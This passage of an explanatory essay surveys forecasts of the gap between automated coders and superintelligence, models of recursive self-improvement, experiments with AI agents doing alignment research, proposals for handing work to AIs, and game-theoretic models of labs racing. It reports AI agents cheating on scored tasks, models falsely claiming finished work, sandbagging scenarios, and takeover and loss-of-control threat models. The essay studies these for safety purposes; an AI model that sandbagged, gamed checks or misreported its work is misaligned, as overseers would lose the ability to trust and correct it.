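| Lifland's adjusted forecast, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Lifland, in AXRP | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years, 80% under about 10 |

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than Alexander does. His median gap is half as long, even though it probably spans a larger increase in capability, because it starts with an automated coder, which can do less than Alexander's AGI, and ends with a superintelligence that has to meet a stricter test. But both put between a quarter and a third of their probability on a gap of less than a year.

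The typical gap between two milestones can be shorter than the difference between their median arrival dates. Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and for top-expert-dominating AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Each interval has a small chance of being very long, which pushes the later median date back by more than the typical interval.

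Alexander's point of no return is a later deadline, because he thinks a takeover would probably require widespread use of AI as well as superhuman ability. He calls his numbers for it hand-wavy. This deadline is also wrong for audits, because they may stop being reliable years before a takeover is possible.

All these forecasts predate METR's November 2026 report. The AI Futures Project's November update suggests a shorter gap, because its dates for the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI are often only months apart.

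In the simulation, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI's abilities to take less time than the one before. Whether this happens depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Better taste speeds up research, while the easiest discoveries run out and slow it down. Let *d* be the length of the first doubling in the factor by which AI speeds up research, and let *b* be the length of each doubling relative to the last. Then *n* doublings take

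*d* × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*).

If the first doubling takes four months, for example, ten doublings take 13 months when *b* is 0.7, roughly the value in the older *AI 2027* forecast. They take almost nine years when *b* is 1.2, the median in the newer simulation. In 38% of the simulation's runs, *b* is below 1. These values of *b* leave out growth in computing power and further automation of coding, so the simulated takeoffs are faster than the formula alone implies.

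The key input, how fast AI improves at research taste, is largely a guess, and Lifland told AXRP that it has hardly been studied in public. Kokotajlo trusts the simulation less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and even those dates are sensitive to assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter, which controls how quickly time horizons accelerate, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

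### Is AI research feeding on itself?

A very short gap becomes much more likely if AI progress can keep accelerating without more researchers or more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when that would happen. Their condition uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

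(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI ability) > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The return to research is the growth rate of that efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This return falls as ideas become harder to find. The other two terms measure how much more efficient algorithms improve AI's capabilities and how much those improvements add to the research effort. If the product of the three terms is below 1, a burst of progress fades unless companies keep adding staff and chips.

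To apply this, Cunningham and colleagues measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, which would give the loop about 60% of the strength it needs. They also see evidence that the loop is getting stronger.

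The 9% figure is based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Estimates of that speed-up differ widely, so the true figure could be well above or below 9%. METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest that the loop has strengthened, but Naam doubts AI's ability to do real research, which would imply a weaker loop.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback and finds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, for example because researchers were already very productive. Progress can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. If companies learn from one another's improvements, progress across the field can become self-amplifying even when progress within each company is not. Even detailed data from one company could therefore miss the change.

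Crossing the threshold would not guarantee rapid progress to superhuman AI either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, which could cause a burst of growth that later stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Further improvements to that process can never raise the total gain above a factor of two while the other stays the same. Experiments could be another bottleneck because they need chips as well as ideas. The paper cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing power for experiments rather than final training runs.

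The paper also distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI could keep getting better at optimising code while improving slowly in fields where good data are scarce and success is hard to check. In that case, an automated coder might arrive years before AI that is superhuman in nearly all fields. However, even a temporary spurt could be long enough to carry AI from human level to well beyond it, and none of this evidence rules that out.

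### What an average hides

Someone can estimate a low overall risk and still think the risk would be very high if the gap were short. Alexander estimates a 20% chance that, with companies' current safety work, the first AI systems to pass the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity. That figure is an average over every gap length he considers possible, including gaps of more than ten years.

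He does not break the 20% down by gap length, but it is easy to see how much room it leaves. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than a year. Let *r* be the risk in those cases and *s* the average risk in all the others. Then

0.25*r* + 0.75*s* = 20%.

If *r* is 50%, *s* is 10%. At the extreme, *r* could be 80% and *s* 0%. If the gap made no difference, both would be 20%. Someone who expects a one-year gap therefore cannot use Alexander's 20% as their own estimate, and they can learn little about their own case from the scenario he considers most likely, in which researchers spend years improving their probes.

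There are good reasons to think *r* is higher than *s*. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its publisher describes as rough, argues that faster takeoffs raise the risk of takeover. The most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to train, monitor and constrain stronger ones. If AI capabilities improve quickly, the trusted models fall too far behind to do this well, and people have less time to react.

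### Would an early arrival be more gradual?

If time near the dangerous level is so valuable, it might be worth reaching AGI sooner to get more of it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a version of this argument in 2023, saying that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination.

The argument's first claim is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, governments tend to act once they can see a problem, and the public can adapt to AI as it improves. The second claim is that an early takeoff would be slower. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, were at the frontier, and they might have found it easier to agree to slow down than a larger and more varied group would later. There was also a smaller compute overhang,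 meaning chips that a new method could immediately put to use. A large overhang could turn gradual progress into a jump.

The overhang part of the argument still has some force. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so if AGI came a year later, more than three times as much computing power could be available to run and improve it. Kokotajlo gives a similar reason for expecting late takeoffs to be extremely fast.

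Even so, the trade is worthwhile only if it gains enough takeoff time for the time given up now. One commenter on a defence of Altman's argument guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months, because hardware would keep improving. If so, pausing is still worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month today. Another commenter objected that companies cannot choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. They could reach AGI sooner and still get a short gap.

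There are also reasons to expect the opposite, that takeoff would be faster if AGI arrived early. If each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AGI comes later and progress beyond it is slower too. Forethought adds that AI can speed up its own development by improving software, improving chip designs or expanding chip production. Software is the fastest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software. A later one would more likely depend on building factories, which takes longer.

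AI Futures Project's simulation shows the same pattern. In 17% of all runs, doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* forecast. The share is 35% among runs in which AI matches the best human coders, at much greater speed and scale, by 2027. The builders assumed that fast progress in coding goes with fast progress in research taste, so this result isn't independent evidence. Kokotajlo himself doubts this correlation because of the chips that would accumulate on a longer timeline.

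Forethought sees one possible advantage in AGI arriving early, unrelated to the length of the gap. Today's models learn first from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. If AGI comes soon, it will probably be built the same way. A later system might instead learn mainly by trial and error in games or simulations, which could make it much harder to align.

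## Can AI systems do enough of the safety work to make up for a short gap?

The argument from a short gap is based on how many months people would need to learn how to make superhuman AI safe. If AI systems did much of that work faster, they could fit years of research into a gap of a few months. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander bases his 20% estimate mainly on this possibility. He argues that the least intelligent AI able to solve the alignment problem might be no smarter than the best human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies, each for the equivalent of centuries of human thought. A million top researchers with centuries to work could probably solve alignment, so the copies probably could too. If that AI arrives before any AI able to seize control, it can solve the problem in time.

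Alexander gives two reasons why the abilities might arrive in the wrong order. First, much alignment work is philosophical, while companies train AI most heavily on tasks with plenty of data, clear right answers and commercial value. AI might therefore learn to run an economy, or to destroy humanity, before it can do good alignment research. Second, a misaligned AI might sandbag, doing the work badly on purpose while appearing to try, and AI may become able to get away with this before it can solve alignment.

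Alexander also replies to both. Companies already train AI to do machine learning research, and some of that skill should carry over to alignment. Some alignment work, such as interpretability, has fairly objective measures of success. A misaligned AI would also need to solve alignment for itself, since otherwise its successor might have different goals. It would have to do the real research in secret while giving people convincing fakes, which is harder than simply failing. He thinks people could plausibly catch this with probes and lie detectors, or by offering one AI a deal in exchange for the real results.

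The reply about successors works only if the AI cares what its successors want. An AI that cared only about earning approval for its current task would have no secret research to expose. It might hand in work that looks good, and people would still have to find out whether the work was actually good.

### How much a human bottleneck costs

Extra copies speed up only the work that AI does. Some of the work will stay at human pace, for instance because people insist on checking the results before they rely on them. Let *f* be the share of the work that stays at human pace, and let *k* be the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

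*S* = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *k*).

Suppose AI does 80% of safety work ten times faster than people and the other 20% stays at human pace. The overall speedup, *S*, is then 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, so a 12-month gap is long enough for work that would take people about 43 months without AI. If half the work stays at human pace, *S* is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and the same gap is long enough for only about 22 months of such work. A project that would take people three years without AI could be finished within the gap in the first case but not in the second.

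The table gives the months of work that fit into a 12-month gap under other assumptions. All these figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *f* or *k* for safety research.

| Share of work at human pace | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster | AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 20% | 43 months | 58 months | 60 months |
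| 5% | 83 months | 202 months | 240 months |
| 1% | 110 months | 603 months | 1,200 months |

When people still do a large share of the work, faster AI hardly helps. The formula assumes that the human and AI parts happen one after the other and that AI can help from the first day of the gap. More would get done if some of the work happened in parallel, and less if AI help started late.

### What automated researchers have achieved

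The most encouraging experiment so far comes partly from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that correct known faults. The ten faults included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

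For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the result with the other agents. The score measured how far the method moved the model from its original behaviour towards perfect behaviour on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

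For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the researchers had hidden from the agents. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault.

The researchers also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, up to eight hours each to suggest ideas on seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants received $150 an hour. New agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

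However, the comparison favoured the agents. They could revise a method after seeing its score, while each person submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest between AI and human researchers.

A smaller experiment comes closer to what Alexander has in mind, because a weaker AI worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training. The score also covered only the same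 ten faults and came from the type of audit that Sonnet had been trying to do well on.

In all these experiments, people had already identified the faults and built ways to measure them, which is a large part of the work. Agents that trained against a single benchmark did not find methods that worked elsewhere. With superhuman AI, the most dangerous faults may be ones that nobody has a test for. Others may appear only when a model works on a task for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. For that reason, Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

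They also monitored the agents for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so this low rate is weak evidence about what a scheming AI would do.

The same model did much worse on questions without a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers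 who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and inadequate tests, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over with a new approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

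Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Even so, their result fits well with the Anthropic experiment. Agents did well when a score showed whether they were making progress, and badly when they had to judge for themselves what would answer the question. Alignment research needs both kinds of work, and nobody knows in what proportion.

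In September 2026, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and limit further progress. These tasks are the bottleneck in the formula. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Alexander's argument depends on an AI of that kind.

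### Errors that nobody notices

Automated alignment research could also fail without sabotage. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess whether the next is scheming. They argue that such a plan could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even if every AI involved is trying to help.

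The difficulty comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. For example, researchers can't safely test whether a superhuman AI would seize power by giving it the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much it reveals about the superhuman system.

People make mistakes in such judgments too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI building a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. Eventually AI may produce arguments that people cannot follow, and many more of them than people can check.

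Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots. Suppose AI produces ten papers with evidence that the next model is safe, all relying on the same theory of how models behave. Together they look convincing, but if the theory is wrong, all ten fail. This weakens Alexander's comparison with a million human researchers, because if one copy overlooks a flaw, the others probably will too.

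Current models do produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and others in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the job 29% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Agents behaved better in an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, reporting disappointing results instead of hiding them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case.

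Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make AI reliable on these judgments. Developers could train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but this requires them to predict how training will generalise. They could also divide a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can make more reliably. People would still have to make some difficult judgments, though, and then combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

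A company with little time can therefore speed up safety research most by having people check less of the AI systems' work, but this makes it more likely to miss important errors.

### When to hand over the work

Some plans resolve this conflict by eventually removing people from most of the work. One advocate of an early handoff considers a case in which the company's nearest rival is three months behind and the remaining safety research would take people 25 to 125 years. Finishing the research in three months would require a speedup of 100 to 500 times. By the formula above, even a 100-fold speedup is impossible if more than 1% of the work stays at human pace.

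*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt and Stastny, 2026) describes a handoff in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building more capable and aligned successors, manage outside dangers, and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny think it is safest to use AI only slightly more capable than this work requires. The AI must not be scheming, and it must be good at aligning the next generation and at finding more time for that work.

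A company can lose control of its AI without deciding to. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over trust, after which people could no longer stop the AI from taking over, from letting it make the big decisions. In the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues, Kokotajlo places the loss of control around September 2027. For at least several months afterwards, executives and politicians still argue about what to do, and the AI obeys their orders. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* adds that someone could be confident an AI would never deceive them and still not want it to decide everything.

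The most detailed proposal for when to prepare a handoff is the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario about managing the arrival of advanced AI. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and is willing to use much of that lead for safety. It proposes that the company keep improving its AI until the AI has the minimum general ability needed for a handoff, and then pause. An AI at that threshold could take over the work if it were also well enough aligned and had some further training in particular skills. It would at least be able to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work.

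The AI does not have to be trustworthy when the pause begins, because the company would use the pause to make it trustworthy and to check the result. Until then, people would limit what it could do and monitor it for sabotage. Pausing earlier would leave the company with weaker AI to help with the research, but if it waited longer, it might no longer be able to control the AI. On this view, more capable AI probably would not speed up the work much at that stage anyway, because people would have to hold it back until they understood its results.

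Under the roadmap, a company should make an exception and pause earlier if its control methods seem likely to fail before the threshold, or if its lead is large enough that it doesn't need to hurry. The writers call the roadmap a very rough draft and concede that an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome.

The threshold depends on which skills AI learns first. If AI stays poor at conceptual research that is hard to check, it will reach the threshold only once it is far better at ordinary AI research. Capabilities would then be advancing very fast when the company tried to pause. One *AI 2040* writer concedes that making AI philosophically competent "may be very difficult and not happen by default". The main scenario allows a very long time to work on this with roughly human-level AI, while the roadmap allows much less. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had a similar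 weakness, since they managed the engineering but lacked judgment about what to investigate.

### Would capability research speed up as much?

AI that helps with safety research can also help build more capable AI, which shortens the gap. Capability research may benefit more because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, its results are usually easy to measure. In the discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, one contributor to the essay argued that safety research is at a permanent disadvantage and that each advance in AI will probably increase that disadvantage.

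AI help could reduce the total amount of safety work done during the gap. Suppose the gap would last 60 months if people did all the research. AI then makes capability research five times faster, which cuts the gap to 12 months, and makes safety research 3.6 times faster. In those 12 months, safety research would advance as far as people alone could take it in about 43 months, which is less than they would have done in the original 60. AI help increases the total only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research.

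The usual reply is that a developer can decide what its AI works on. Another commenter in the same discussion estimated that a company might have three million years of AI labour available per year by the time of a handoff. If it used 20% of that for safety, it would get about as much work done in two months as 10,000 top experts could in eight years, and in six months about as much as they could in 25. The company could also pause all capability research, so that faster progress there would no longer shorten the gap.

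The estimate assumes that the AI is already aligned and better than top experts at safety research. MIRI's contributor objected that this takes for granted much of what is in dispute. The commenter agreed that developers might fail to produce such an AI, and estimated about a 40% chance that an AI of that ability would scheme if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. But he argued that the central task would then be to align roughly human-level AI, which is easier to study than superhuman AI.

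Even a large supply of AI labour helps only with the work that AI can do well. In the earlier example, where 20% of the work stays at human pace, making AI 100 times faster instead of 10 raises the total from 43 months of work to 58. The company would also have to give safety research more computing power for experiments. OpenAI warns against assuming that safety will keep pace with capabilities. Moving AI labour to safety research could help it keep pace, but would take that labour from the work that keeps the company ahead of its rivals.

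## Why might competing labs do less for safety than each of them wants?

A lab that shifts AI labour to safety research bears the whole loss to its other work, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. A lab that moves faster gets the full advantage of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger, because a catastrophe would also hurt its rivals and the public.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three labs each expect to be worth $100 billion if no catastrophe happens. One of them can speed up by skipping some tests, which adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. That costs each lab $1 billion on average. If the faster lab also takes $2 billion of business from its rivals, half from each, it ends up $1 billion better off and they each end up $2 billion worse off. But the rivals can do the same. If all three speed up, none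 of them gains any business, the chance of catastrophe rises by three points, and each lab is $3 billion worse off than if they had all kept the tests.

The pressure on labs to do less for safety depends on how close the race is, how many labs are in it, how much each would lose by coming second, and whether the others slow down when one does.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so a team can make up for lower skill by skipping precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

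A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. The leader would like complete safety. But if it chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the other team lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back only if

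*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, to keep the other team from competing. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader can keep the other team from competing while maintaining complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

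Both teams are worse off as a result. In the first case, if the trailing team could make a binding promise not to compete, the leader would choose complete safety, which would raise its own payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the trailing team's from 0.2 to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by skipping precautions. The table uses their formulas with *μ* set to 2, so capability can vary twice as much as safety.

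| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk in these cases. Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises it too, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing cannot tell whether cutting them would change the result. But adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

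The model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it after seeing what a rival does.

### How much would a common rule slow the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem and measures it in months. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. Gan compares what happens when labs choose separately with what happens under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their combined payoff.

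| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
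| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The cases differ in how much danger another month of delay must remove before anyone accepts it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, a month of delay is worth accepting if it lowers that total by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25%. A racing lab requires a reduction of at least

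*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of labs, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is *Nr* because each of three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds, so delay has to remove three times as much danger to justify the same wait. With Gan's numbers, this term is 0.75%. The second term, the business a lab would lose to faster rivals, is 7.5%. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if it removes 8.3% of hazard, 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

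Competition for the reward of arriving first seems to be the main cause, but its share depends on the order in which the causes are removed. If arriving first brought no reward, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the level under a common rule. If labs first had to take into account all the danger they add, removing the reward afterwards would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. Gan repeats the calculation for a world in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The average there falls to 44%, so labs' neglect of the harm they do to one another matters more than the reward.

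One lab can't reduce the risk much by itself. If one of the three cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule for all three would reduce it about four times as much.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces risk less than one might expect. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the racing labs respond by putting all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it would lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

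Fully open research would slow the labs to the pace a common rule would set. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would weigh the whole danger of moving faster against the whole benefit. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. This is consistent with what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because the teams in their model learn how far ahead a rival is but can't copy its work.

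In Gan's main model, having more labs makes the race faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, contains a related result, which Gan cites, that dividing the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Gan finds that labs may race less hard as their number grows if each extra lab adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total. Even then, total risk rises with the number of labs in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

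These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real lab. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose inputs are judgments. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chose *κ* to produce that share. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and only its comparison with the other cases is a result. The 69 months also depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured, and on counting only the labs' own stakes, not what customers would lose by waiting or what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

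### Can fear of disaster restrain the race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger would not make developers slow down out of self-interest if everyone would suffer the disaster equally. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause each of two developers a loss of *D*, whichever of them deploys first. A developer expects to lose *pD* whether it goes first or waits, because its rival will deploy if it doesn't. The size of *D* therefore has no effect on the decision, which depends only on the prize for going first, and Tan assumes that the developer in second place gets almost nothing. A greater danger then means that developers go ahead in more cases where they expect to lose overall. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not stop the race, since the prize would still be there afterwards.

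The argument depends on the rival going ahead anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, representing progress in alignment research and in institutions. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit.

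The result depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs. When it is low, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone) is for both firms to race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Under pacing, two firms that are level advance only as fast as the safety threshold, while a firm that is ahead stops at some point and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate hazards, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the firms may race only because each expects the other to, even though pacing would serve them at least as well.

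In the simplest version, the hazard has one constant value, *λ*, above the threshold. Let *m* be the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Starting level at the threshold, they do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)*m*.

If racing would increase profits by 6% a year, for example, and safety progresses at half of top speed, both firms do better by pacing once the hazard reaches 3% a year. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and firms are more patient. But the firms may race even if safety progresses at almost top speed, because each may expect the other to race.

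Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its new capabilities for some months, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals usually increases the danger, but the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. In the later model, a firm that sees its rival cheating can go back to racing, and that threat helps keep both firms slow.

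Tan mentions another model, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of moving first. In that model the developers choose before the race begins, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a rival would respond to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a firm with a clear lead can reduce it by pausing alone, but a firm that is level with a determined rival can't.

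### An experiment with people in a race

These models assume perfectly rational players who work out the best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do. Its main analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs, who each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds.

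| Payoff per round | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The participant with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tied pair split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option.

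These rules put each person's interest in strong conflict with the pair's. Over nine rounds, two people who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe would each earn an average of 61 units if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. But a person playing against someone who always chose safe could win the whole prize with a single unsafe choice, which was worth about 99 units on average even when the maximum risk was 90%.

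Participants chose the unsafe option in 64% of later rounds when the maximum risk was 10% and in about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. In a plan registered before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers also predicted in the plan that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would influence how they played, and the data did not support that either. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

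They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. In the simpler analyses, a rival's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round. The association was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being less careful than others throughout.

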